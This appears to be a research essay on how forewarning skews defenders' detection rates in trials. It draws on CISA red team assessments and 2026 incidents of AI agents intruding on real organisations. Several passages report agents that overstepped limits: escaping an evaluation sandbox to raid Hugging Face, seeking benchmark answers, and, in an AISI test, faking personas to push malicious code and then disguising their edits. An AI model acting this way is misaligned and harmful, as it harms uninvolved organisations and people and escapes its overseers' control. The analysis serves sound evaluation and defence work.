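The defenders' tools may be badly adjusted. Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft's advice to run each new protective rule for 30 days in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and to add exceptions for the organisation's own software before the rule blocks anything, whereas the defenders in *Cyber-Physical War Gaming* have two hours. A trial may also leave useful tools switched off. Prinos and Brush left the product's cloud-based protection off because Microsoft could change it during the experiment, which probably lowered detection compared with what a paying customer would get.

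However, poor tuning matters much less on a quiet range than it would in a trial on a busy network. Defenders tune rules mainly to stop them reacting to harmless activity, and a simulated company with no employees produces little of that, so defenders there can turn every rule on.

A trial also gives defenders less time. Suppose the chance of recognising each trace is 50% in a trial and 15% in routine work, as before, and an intruder leaves three traces on the first day and 17 more over the following weeks. A one-day trial would catch 88% of such intruders, while a SOC would catch 39% by the end of the first day and 96% eventually. The trial would therefore overstate first-day detection and understate eventual detection. Later detections may still prevent blackmail or sabotage that takes weeks to prepare, but they come too late to protect files stolen on the first evening.

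The time limit is less artificial for an AI intruder than for a human one. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker compromised the undefended company network in just over four hours, which fits within a working day. Compressing a human campaign of several weeks into a day removes opportunities for detection, but it also puts the remaining traces closer together, which makes them easier for defenders to connect.

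Rules against blocking reduce the number of intruders that defenders expel, but not necessarily the number they recognise. Such rules can even help defenders recognise more intruders, because an intruder who stays in the network keeps leaving traces. Exercises like Locked Shields are fairly realistic in limiting blocking, since a real SOC can't shut down a company's email whenever it becomes suspicious. The university's IT staff were under a much stricter limit and let through actions that their defences would otherwise have stopped. Counting those actions as successful intrusions would make the university look far less protected than it was.

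The defenders' greatest disadvantage is probably that the network is unfamiliar. This lowers their sensitivity, d′, which reduces the detection rate, while forewarning lowers their criterion, which raises it.

For example, suppose an analyst has a d′ of 3 at work and 1.5 on a cyber range. As in the earlier example, 1 in 5,000 alerts is real on an ordinary day and 2 in 102 on the day of an announced attack, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With the best criterion for each situation, the analyst would catch about 49% of attacks at work and 77% in the trial. The trial would overstate the analyst's detection rate at work by nearly 30 percentage points, even though on the range the analyst is half as good at telling attacks from harmless activity.

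But people tend to adjust their criterion too little. If the analyst moves it only halfway from the midpoint between the two curves to the best position, the hit rate at work rises to about 77%, the same as in the trial. The vigilance gap disappears, but the trial gives the correct hit rate only by coincidence. The false alarm rates would reveal this, because the analyst would wrongly report about 1% of harmless alerts at work and 23% in the trial.

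Which effect is larger probably depends on how the organisers run the trial. A Locked Shields team has had more than a week to learn the network, can bring its own tools and knows that attacks will keep coming, so forewarning should more than make up for the unfamiliar surroundings. A few volunteers using an unfamiliar dashboard for an afternoon could easily detect less than they would at their own desks. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment found 18 percentage points more of the cancers when they knew about the test, but they read the same kind of image in both settings and lost no local knowledge. The equivalent for security staff would be an announced attack on the network they defend every day, and that is where there is most reason to expect an overstated detection rate.

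## Red team assessments that defenders were not told about

The most detailed public accounts of no-notice assessments come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its red team attacks government bodies and operators of essential services, and occasionally publishes what happened. Defenders at three of the five organisations discussed here failed to discover the red team on their own. Defenders at a fourth isolated the first compromised computers within minutes.

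### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023, CISA began an assessment of a large civilian federal agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD, and it published the results in 2024. In the first phase of a SILENTSHIELD assessment, the red team imitates a hostile state's hackers for a long period without warning the defenders, partly to measure how long such an intruder could stay in the network. In the second, it works openly with the defenders to improve their methods. At this agency, the first phase lasted about five months and the second about three.

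The red team exploited a known flaw in a web server that the agency had not patched, which gave it access to a group of servers running the Solaris operating system. It also sent phishing emails, and one employee opened a malicious file, which gave the team a foothold on the Windows network. The team then found a former employee's list of administrators' passwords on an internal file share. Nobody had changed two of those passwords for more than eight years. The team eventually controlled the whole Windows network and moved from there into a partner organisation's network.

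According to CISA, the defenders did not detect the red team during this phase, although their agency had plenty of evidence. Its EDR software detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the file from the phishing email, but the defenders' daily procedures did not always include reading EDR alerts. The administrators of the Solaris servers also noticed odd network behaviour and investigated it for weeks, but the SOC never heard about their investigation. The administrators searched for files, recorded outgoing traffic and probed the outside server that the red team was using to send commands. The red team watched them do this, then reinstalled its software under a new file path and switched to a different server.

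Whether the agency "detected" the attack therefore depends on what counts as detection. The software detected it if quarantining a file is enough, and the administrators did if an employee's suspicion is enough. CISA's verdict reflects that the people responsible for responding to intrusions had not realised there was one. A trial that credited defenders with every alert their tools raised would have given this agency a respectable score.

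Forewarning would probably have made a large difference here without making anyone more skilled. A SOC that expected an attack would surely have read its EDR alerts, and the administrators would have known to report strange traffic. Even forewarned analysts, though, would have had to go looking for the 8 gigabytes of data that a bug in one of the red team's tools sent out of the network in a single afternoon, because the agency's monitoring tools did not flag the traffic as unusual.

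The same weakness has helped real intruders. In an advisory about an attack on a federal agency, CISA reported that staff had not reviewed EDR alerts continuously and had missed an alert from one of the affected servers. Another server had no endpoint protection. The intruders went undetected for three weeks.

### Noise that nobody heard

After achieving its main goals, the SILENTSHIELD team switched to a wider range of tools and imitated less sophisticated attackers to attract the defenders' attention. The SOC did not visibly respond. CISA (2023) described a similar result in an earlier assessment, where an organisation with a "mature cyber posture" failed to detect the red team at any point, even when the team tried to trigger a security response.

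These results qualify the argument that a noisy intruder gets caught with or without forewarning. That argument holds only if each trace gives the defenders some chance, however small, of noticing. If nobody reads the alerts, that chance is zero, no matter how many alerts the intruder triggers.

Suppose that nobody reads the relevant alerts at 40% of organisations, while the rest have a 15% chance of detecting an intruder from each trace, as in earlier examples. After a very noisy intruder has left 20 traces, 58% of organisations will have detected it, compared with 96% if all of them read their alerts. If a warning makes every organisation read its alerts and raises the chance per trace to 50%, nearly 100% will detect it. The warning then raises detection by about 42 percentage points, instead of the 4 it would add if every organisation already read its alerts. The 40% is invented, but the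 calculation shows why a clumsy AI attacker that failed against attentive defenders in a trial could still do well against some organisations.

Earlier exercises may also have misled the federal agency's defenders. They were used to catching the agency's internal red teams, which relied on particular methods, and CISA's different methods got past nearly all of their detection rules. Success against a familiar attacker is therefore weak evidence that defenders will detect an unfamiliar one. The same problem could arise if an AI developer tests successive versions of its model against one group of defenders, who would gradually learn how that model behaves.

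### What happened after the SOC was told

CISA officially told the SOC about the assessment five months after it began. Until then, the agency had not asked whether any suspicious activity belonged to the red team, and did not appear to be actively investigating such activity. CISA then held weekly discussions with the SOC, the system administrators and senior technical staff. CISA reports that the agency responded measurably faster to known techniques and developed new detection methods that uncovered previously unknown ones. Once staff began responding quickly to EDR alerts as part of their daily work, the SOC spotted new attempts to move between machines.

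The same defenders did better on the same network after learning of the attack, but this improvement doesn't isolate the vigilance gap because much else changed at the same time. CISA proposed new ways of detecting intruders, explained how its techniques had evaded the existing rules, and helped change the SOC's daily routine. Technical staff discovered that several firewalls had been switched off or wrongly configured, and repaired them with the red team's help. Any of these changes could have improved detection without making anyone more vigilant.

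CISA did not tell the defenders which machines it had compromised, what its files were called or which internet domains it was using. They had to find these for themselves, so their improvement wasn't just a matter of looking up the answers. But CISA published no detection rates for the two phases, so even the combined effect of notice and coaching can't be quantified.

Some of the improvement could also continue after the assessment. An organisation can read its EDR alerts every day whether or not it expects an attack. If it keeps doing so, its routine detection rate rises and the vigilance gap shrinks. It is harder for people to sustain the extra effort they make when they know an intruder is present. To separate the two effects, CISA would have had to tell the SOC about the attack and then wait a few weeks before offering any help.

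Even after being told about the red team and coached weekly, the defenders missed some of its activity. After identifying one of the red team's programs, they wrote rules that found several similar ones but missed all six other systems the team was using to control compromised machines. Forensic analysts also misjudged when the intrusion had happened because they trusted file dates that the red team had falsified.

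Some of the evidence had probably been lost by then, because the agency kept certain logs for only 60 to 90 days. After five months, those logs would no longer have covered the first two or three months of the intrusion. Defenders in an announced trial know from the start to save everything. The agency's performance after SILENTSHIELD's late notice is therefore a poor guide to how well it would have done with advance warning, and probably understates it.

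### A hint about where to look

During the first phase, soon after breaking in through the unpatched web server, the red team warned the agency's trusted agents about the flaw. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers. CISA says an investigation would have turned up signs of the intrusion and should have led to a full response.

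CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment requested by another organisation, a critical infrastructure operator, whose defenders made better use of the same kind of hint. After CISA notified them of the vulnerability that the red team had used to get in, they detected much of the team's activity on their Linux machines.

Unlike the announcement of a trial, a vulnerability notice tells defenders where an intruder might be, but not that there is one. Organisations also receive such notices in their ordinary work. The federal agency appears to have treated its notice as a request to install a patch, while the infrastructure operator found an intrusion. There are only two cases, and the organisations surely differed in other ways, but they suggest that a warning's effect depends on whether the people who receive it ask if someone has already got in.

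Defenders in an AI trial can hardly misunderstand their warning, because they are there to look for the intruder. In a working organisation, a warning may go to staff who keep servers running, and the security operations centre may not learn of it for weeks.

### Two SOCs and similar attacks

In August 2026, CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory about two red team assessments it carried out at the same time with similar methods. Organisation A was in the government services sector, and Organisation B was a water and wastewater utility. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that organisations request these assessments voluntarily.

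| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations compromised by phishing | 4 | 3 |
| SOC's response to the first alerts | None | Isolated the workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Later responses | None | Isolated a machine near the industrial control network and blocked a cloud account |
| Did the red team eventually control the domain? | Yes | Yes, after trusted agents gave it a new foothold |

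Organisation A's tools raised alerts about the red team but rated them as low or medium severity. The alerts were lost among thousands of false alarms from ordinary business, many of which had higher ratings. Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) adds that the organisation had several SOCs whose staff did not communicate with one another and could not see one another's detection tools.

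Analysts reviewed at least one alert, about a server used to manage the organisation's other computers. They could not work out who owned the server and dismissed the alert as a false positive, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). They also had no procedures for passing a problem to someone more senior and little authority to act themselves.

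Forewarning might have reversed this decision. The evidence was ambiguous, and on an ordinary day a server with no obvious owner is more likely to indicate poor record-keeping than an attack. An analyst who knew a red team was at work would have had much more reason to keep asking. However, a warning alone would not have revealed who owned the server or given anyone permission to disconnect it.

The alerts at Organisation B were not obviously more alarming than those at Organisation A. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance blog that quotes the advisory at length, reports that each malicious file set off a medium-severity alert about a program loading an unexpected component. The SOC isolated all three machines, analysed them and reinstalled their software. The two attacks began similarly, but the red team sent its phishing emails to Organisation A's staff from one of the organisation's own addresses.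 That would make employees more likely to open the file, but it would not by itself explain why the SOC there ignored the resulting alerts.

WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and to giving defenders the authority to act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, has an interest in encouraging its members, but its explanation matches CISA's criticisms of Organisation A.

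In signal detection terms, knowing what is normal raises analysts' sensitivity, and removing false alarms justifies a lower criterion. Organisation B may therefore have permanently given its analysts some of the advantages that forewarned defenders have only during a trial.

### Did either SOC know?

News reports about the advisory do not say what CISA told either SOC beforehand. The red team's behaviour suggests that Organisation A's SOC had no warning. After gaining access to cloud accounts, the team read the security staff's emails to see whether they had noticed the intrusion. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the team recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on SOC workstations for the same purpose, and that the organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards.

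Reading defenders' messages is also a good way to check whether a test is still secret. The hospital staff who recognised undercover hand hygiene auditors warned their colleagues, and defenders who hear rumours of a red team could do the same. A red team that finds such a warning knows that the rest of the assessment no longer measures routine detection.

Organisation B's SOC probably had no warning of the phishing either. After the SOC cut off the red team, the trusted agents ran the team's software on a chosen computer to recreate the access the team would have had if nobody had noticed. This arrangement makes most sense if the other defenders did not know about the assessment.

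By then, the SOC's analysts had dealt with three compromised computers in a short time, so they had good reason to expect another attempt even if nobody had told them about the test. When they later isolated the machine near the industrial control network, they may have been closer to forewarned defenders than to staff on an ordinary shift. The three initial responses are therefore better evidence of how the utility performed in routine work.

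### Routine work has no single detection rate

At the point of entry, one organisation's SOC acted on none of its four compromised workstations and the other's acted on all three of its own, although neither SOC appears to have been warned. This difference is larger than the 18-percentage-point gap between routine work and the laboratory for radiologists who read the same mammograms in both settings. Defenders' normal working conditions may therefore affect detection at least as much as advance warning does.

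This makes it hard to correct a trial's result with one standard deduction. Suppose forewarned defenders catch 90% of such phishing attacks in a trial. Taken at face value, Organisation A's record of 0% would mean the trial overstated its detection by 90 percentage points, while Organisation B's 100% would mean the trial understated its detection by 10. Deducting the average overstatement of 40 points would give 50%, far from either organisation's record.

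The two records are very small. The workstations at each organisation shared the same tools and staff, so each SOC provides one observation rather than three or four. CISA may also have published these two assessments together because their results were so different. They show that results can vary widely, but not how many organisations are at either end of the range.

Organisation B's quick response did not fully protect it. Working from the computer that the trusted agents provided, the red team found a password stored in readable text, used it to take control of the domain, and later gained access to every employee's mailbox. Paganini notes that the utility's detection rules flagged one of the team's cloud tools and an unusual volume of requests, but only after the team had got into the cloud. A SOC can evidently be excellent at recognising malicious files on workstations but much weaker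 at detecting later stages of the same attack.

A persistent attacker would also get more than three tries. If a SOC isolates 90% of compromised workstations in time, and its failures are independent, an attacker who compromises 20 workstations has an 88% chance of keeping at least one. A trial should therefore report both how often defenders prevent a foothold and how often they catch an intruder who already has one, because the two rates may be very different.

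### Long attacks and short exercises

CISA's first phase at the federal agency was longer than a typical exercise as well as unannounced. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions, made the same two changes together. It judged short exercises to be an unrealistic test of cyber defence and introduced the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, a red team that can operate all year instead of only during an exercise.

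A long assessment is more realistic because a real intruder can wait for a weakness to appear, learn how administrators behave and avoid doing anything conspicuous, while a red team with only a week has to hurry. But defenders in a long assessment also don't know when to expect the attack, so a fall in detection could come from either the red team's extra time or the defenders' uncertainty.

An invented example shows how hard it is to separate them. Suppose a hurried attacker leaves ten traces and a patient one leaves three. As in earlier examples, each trace gives defenders a 50% chance of detection if they expect an attack and a 15% chance if they do not:

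| | Hurried attack | Patient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders expect it | 99.9% | 88% |
| Defenders do not expect it | 80% | 39% |

Detection falls from 99.9% in a short announced exercise to 39% in a long unannounced one, a drop of about 61 points. Removing the warning alone would lower detection by 20 points for the hurried attack and 49 for the patient one. Attributing the whole drop to vigilance would therefore overstate the effect of vigilance by about 41 points for the hurried attack and 12 for the patient one.

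The left-hand column is more relevant to an AI intruder that finishes within hours, because its attack would be hurried both in a trial and in real use. But someone who wanted to steal data quietly could instruct the same AI to do very little each day. A trial that lasts one afternoon would not show how well the AI could follow that instruction, or whether defenders would notice.

A permanent red team does not recreate routine conditions perfectly either. If defenders know it exists, they have a weak form of notice all year. This could keep them more alert than staff elsewhere, though the hand-washing studies suggest that such an effect may fade. It could also make them less worried by a real intrusion, because they can assume the suspicious activity is the red team's.

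### The missing comparison

None of these assessments included an announced version of the same attack. They provide examples of D(routine), the share of attacks that defenders catch in routine work, but no detection rate for announced attacks to subtract it from. Organisation A might have caught the red team at once if it had known the date, or its separate SOCs and unidentified servers might still have prevented it from detecting the attack.

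The organisations are also not a representative sample. Those that request an assessment may care more about security than most, or may already suspect a problem. CISA then decides which results to publish, and Starks describes such public reports as rare. An assessment with dramatic failures offers other organisations more lessons than one in which little happened. Secret tests that regulators require, as European rules do for certain financial firms, reduce self-selection by organisations but not necessarily selective publication.

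Even a random sample of five organisations would give only a very rough estimate. If three of the five failed to discover a red team by themselves, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among all organisations would be about 15% to 95%.

A proper comparison would choose at random which organisations receive a warning and then attack all of them in the same way. The number of organisations needed depends heavily on how much the warning changes detection rates. If forewarned organisations caught 88% of attacks and the others 70%, as with the radiologists' cancers, the study would need roughly 75 organisations per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rates were 88% and 39%, as in the patient attack above, about a dozen per group would be enough. Month-long operations by human red teams would make even the smaller study expensive. AI attackers could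 make it much cheaper, and they would repeat the same attack more consistently than people can.

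## AI intrusions into organisations that were not expecting them

Since 2025, AI agents have broken into organisations that had not agreed to any test and whose defenders had no warning. Spies or criminals used some of the agents. Others belonged to AI developers, and went beyond an evaluation or research task and entered systems without permission. These intrusions show how defenders respond to an AI intruder in routine work, but only where we know who noticed the intrusion.

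For most of the cases below, we don't.

| Intrusion | When it began | Who noticed first | How, and after how long | Did the victim know before anyone told it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign against about 30 targets | 2025 | Anthropic | Suspicious use of its model, Claude; delay unknown | Unknown |
| Nine Mexican government targets | Unknown | Unknown | Security firm recovered the attacker's materials; campaign lasted about seven weeks | Unknown |
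| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic disclosed it in July | Unknown |
| Three companies entered by a Gemini model | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | Unknown | Government heard in September | Unknown |
| OpenAI's research systems | 8 July 2026 | OpenAI | Alert about unusual account activity, after 11 days | Yes |
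| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | AI-assisted triage; intruder cut off after about two days | Yes |
| People targeted by agents in an AISI test | 25 July 2026 | Probably one of the targets | Suspicious code; AISI noticed after about three days | Yes, in at least one case |
| 395 organisations using PaperCut software | Unknown | Unknown | Security firm reported it in September 2026 | Unknown |
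| Several Indian organisations | Unknown | The AI developers | Internal reviews; delay unknown | No |
| Unnamed company (unverified) | 2026 | The company | Outage, after about four and a half hours | Yes |

The table leaves out incidents in which there may have been nothing for defenders to catch. For example, OpenAI's agents copied public information from US government websites and posted it elsewhere, but the company found no unauthorised access to accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows*. The table also leaves out an incident in October 2026, when AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, because *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the speed of the intrusion, not how soon anyone noticed it.

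### A weekend at Hugging Face

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached it through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and searched Hugging Face for the answers to their tasks.

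OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. On the first day, an agent published a dataset that made a server return its own files, including credentials. Other agents soon ran commands on that server, and in under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrative access across several groups of machines. The next day they copied a private archive belonging to a cybersecurity benchmark. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

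Hugging Face knew about the breach before anyone told it. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI discovered that the intruder was its own agents, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

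Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the first signals came from a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security records. However, the warning seems to have reached people late. According to noze's summary of the company's fuller report, several tools produced signals, but the alerts' priority did not rise as it should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the software connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the breach, writes for SANS that each early probe on its own fell below the thresholds for escalation.

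These accounts differ on whether the software connected the evidence in time, but in all of them it had evidence that people did not act on. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that Hugging Face's defences blocked attempted attacks for several days before the intruder succeeded, without anyone reacting.

The timing probably mattered, because 11 July was a Saturday and 13 July a Monday. Discoveries at NCSA also peaked on Mondays. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". Its disclosure omits when a person first read the warning, so the delay could have been up to about two days.

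A team expecting an AI intruder that Saturday would surely have had someone watching, and noze counts 7,677 attacker actions on that day alone. Hugging Face caught the intruder in routine work, so a trial that recorded only whether defenders eventually caught it would show no vigilance gap. The gap would appear if the trial recorded whether they caught it before it copied anything important.

The length of the delay also depends on when the intrusion is considered to have started. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, beginning at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. That start time would make the campaign four and a half days long, but the first stage took place on other organisations' computers, where Hugging Face's defenders could not have seen it.

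Forewarning could also have helped with the response. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run themselves. A team with a week's notice could have discovered the blocking in a rehearsal.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

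OpenAI operated the agents and was also one of their victims, since they broke into its research systems. Its staff had earlier chances to stop them. Around 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal team saw some of them doing so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

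On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for network services it could connect to. Responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages to one another. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory. This time responders found an unauthorised user and signs that somebody had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline that day, and evaluations resumed on 7 July with new restrictions. By 8 July, agents had found another way out. The third alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It concerned unusual account activity and led responders to the agents within hours.

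The first alert shows how knowing about a test can make defenders less likely to intervene. A port sweep on an ordinary company network may mean that an intruder is looking for a way in. OpenAI's responders could attribute it to the company's own agents, because the company had told them to hack something. The responders correctly identified the source of the activity but were wrong to think it could safely continue. The IT staff in the ARTEMIS study could have explained anything suspicious on the university's network in a similar way.

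The effect of a warning therefore depends on its content. Telling staff that an intruder is coming and that they must stop it lowers their criterion for reporting suspicious activity, whereas telling them that the organisation is running a hacking test this week gives them a reason to dismiss such activity and could raise the criterion. Defenders in AI trials normally get the first kind of warning.

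OpenAI also had a communication problem like the one CISA found at the federal agency. The June responders had seen the improvised message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand the significance of the agents' messages. An announced trial in which all the defenders share a room would probably not reproduce that failure.

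All three alerts came at weekends and people looked at each of them, so a weekend does not by itself prevent a response. The conclusions staff drew from the alerts made more difference. This history comes mostly from OpenAI. Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with METR, concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine OpenAI's investigation.

### A reviewer who refused the code

AISI had its own incident two weeks later. It was testing seven models on two cyber ranges and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

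The activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

AISI took about three days to notice the incident and one hour to contain it. The monitoring may have worked better than the three days suggest, because the agent could have started using Tor long after its first unauthorised action. But AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The staff knew that AI agents were trying to hack a simulated network but had not anticipated that the agents would target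 real people.

Some of those people did better. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That challenge probably came before AISI knew anything was wrong, because AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert. Another member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

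Nobody had warned the maintainers, so this is an example of routine vigilance catching an AI attacker. Their task was easier than a SOC analyst's in one respect, because a maintainer reviewing a stranger's code already has it on the screen and is supposed to look for faults, while an analyst first has to pick the right alert out of thousands. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

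### Victims who heard from someone else

The clearest failures to detect AI intruders occurred in India. On 15 October 2026, the government's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, announced that AI developers had reported agents entering the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluations. The agents had read business records, including personal and confidential material. None of the organisations had noticed. The developers discovered every intrusion while reviewing their own records, according to *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* in The Indian Express.

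One victim was an IT services company in Noida that had done work for an American firm, whose information the agent was using. Another had stored important passwords in plain text. CERT-In said the agents got in through credentials and connection settings exposed in public code and elsewhere, and through cloud accounts with excessive permissions.

An intruder who signs in with a valid password may raise no alert, so these organisations may have had no warning to act on. Telling them to expect an attack might have prompted someone to look for exposed passwords or unfamiliar sign-ins. But a smaller company without a SOC may have had nobody to check and no useful logs. Its detection rate would then be close to zero with or without notice, and very little of a trial's overstatement of detection would come from defenders expecting an attack.

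The Australian case could be similar. An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal in June 2026, and the government heard about it in September. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the agent as having hacked a national healthcare database while doing research. The portal's staff may have noticed the intrusion before the government was told. Hugging Face had caught the agents that attacked it a week before it was told whose they were.

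The same doubt applies to the three companies that a Gemini model entered in May 2026 and to the three organisations breached by Anthropic's models. Anadolu Agency reported that the Anthropic breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. If none of the victims noticed before Anthropic's announcement at the end of July, some of the intrusions went undetected for months. If they did notice but didn't know who was responsible, the cases would count in favour of routine detection.

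In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which a group linked to China used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. Anthropic said it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated, and notified the affected organisations. Unlike the victims, it could see the attackers' instructions to its model. The case is evidence that a developer can detect misuse of its own service, but only weak evidence about whether a SOC would have detected the resulting intrusions.

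Evidence of an intrusion can also come from materials the attacker leaves behind. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an online wiki, describes one person who used two AI services against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks. The firm Gambit Security disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. Some of the agencies may have noticed the attack long before the campaign ended.

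### Attacks that finish before anyone looks

Criminals have less reason than an evaluation agent to stop after reading a few files. In September 2026, the security firm GreyNoise reported that an AI-run campaign against PaperCut, a printer-management program, had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker gained control of the network's domain seven minutes after getting in, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*. Most victims did not lose control of their domains, and at another organisation a firewall automatically blocked the attempt.

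Seven minutes gives people little time to notice an attack and respond. Even the utility whose SOC isolated workstations 2, 10 and 20 minutes after the first alerts would have been in time only once out of three. Forewarned defenders sitting at their screens might have reacted in time at the school, so the vigilance gap could be very large when a fast attack hits an organisation with competent staff. The gap would disappear for an attack lasting a few seconds, because nobody could react in time.

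David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described a more extreme breach at an unnamed customer on CNN. He said AI agents had entered with valid credentials, stolen a substantial amount of data and encrypted the company's files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems failed. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the account.

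If this is accurate, the company noticed the damage but not the intrusion. Almost every ransomware victim finds out eventually, because the attacker locks its files and demands payment. Counting such cases as detected intrusions would overstate how well defenders detect attacks.

### How intrusions become known

Most breaches become public because somebody, often the victim, detected them. Intrusions that nobody noticed are absent from the record, so even if victims discovered every published breach themselves, they could still be missing most intrusions.

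AI developers' records offer a way to partly get around this problem. An agent running on a developer's computers leaves a log of its actions there, whether or not the victim notices anything. The developer can search those logs and find intrusions that no victim would have reported.

Suppose, for example, that AI agents carry out 1,000 intrusions. Victims notice 20% of them, and developers' reviews find 30%, regardless of whether the victim noticed:

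| Intrusions counted | Number | Noticed by the victim | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Those that victims report | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Those known from either side | 440 | 200 | 45% |
| Those that developers find | 300 | 60 | 20% |

Only the developers' list gives the true rate. Ecologists reason the same way when they tag the fish from one catch and count how many in a second catch have tags.

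The Hugging Face breach belongs on such a list even though the victim announced it first. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July led its staff to Hugging Face's credentials a day later, so the intrusion would probably have become known anyway. It is therefore fairer evidence of successful routine detection than the case at Kennedy's unnamed company, which we might never have heard of if the company's systems had not failed.

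The developers' list gives an accurate detection rate for victims only if developers are as likely to find the intrusions that victims miss as the ones they notice. In practice, a noisy agent is easier for both to notice. Suppose that half of the 1,000 intrusions are noisy, and that victims notice 35% of these and developers 50%. Of the quiet half, victims notice 5% and developers 10%. Victims still notice 20% of all intrusions and developers 30%, but victims have noticed 30% of the intrusions on the developers' list, so the list overstates the victims' detection rate by half.

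Decisions about what to disclose can have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer finds 300 intrusions, of which victims noticed 60, and announces only those in which the agent got hold of something important. If 30 victims noticed early enough to prevent that, and the agent succeeded in the other 270 cases, the published list will omit those 30 and show a detection rate of 11% (30 of 270) instead of 20% (60 of 300).

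In the Indian cases, the agents entered through exposed passwords and loose permissions. Organisations that leave passwords in public code probably also watch their networks less carefully, so their record would understate how well an average organisation detects intruders.

### Too few cases for a rate

If we count only Hugging Face and the two Indian organisations that The Indian Express describes, one of the three victims noticed the intrusion before being told about it. Even if these three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

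They are far from that. Hugging Face had a security team and AI software to analyse its alerts, while CERT-In was concerned about smaller organisations that may be poorly equipped. The result would also depend on what we count, since Hugging Face is one victim but Redwood Research estimates that the incident involved roughly 1,200 agents. If we learned how many of PaperCut's 395 affected users had noticed, that single campaign would outweigh everything else in the table.

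The agents in these cases may also have been easier to detect than a careful attacker. McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, calls the Hugging Face attack loud and says that existing detections caught it. He explains that training rewards an agent for completing its task but not for going unnoticed. This explanation is plausible, although he works for Sophos, which sells such detections. Most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed, according to Fortune (2026), and so many failures would normally give defenders repeated chances to notice the attack.

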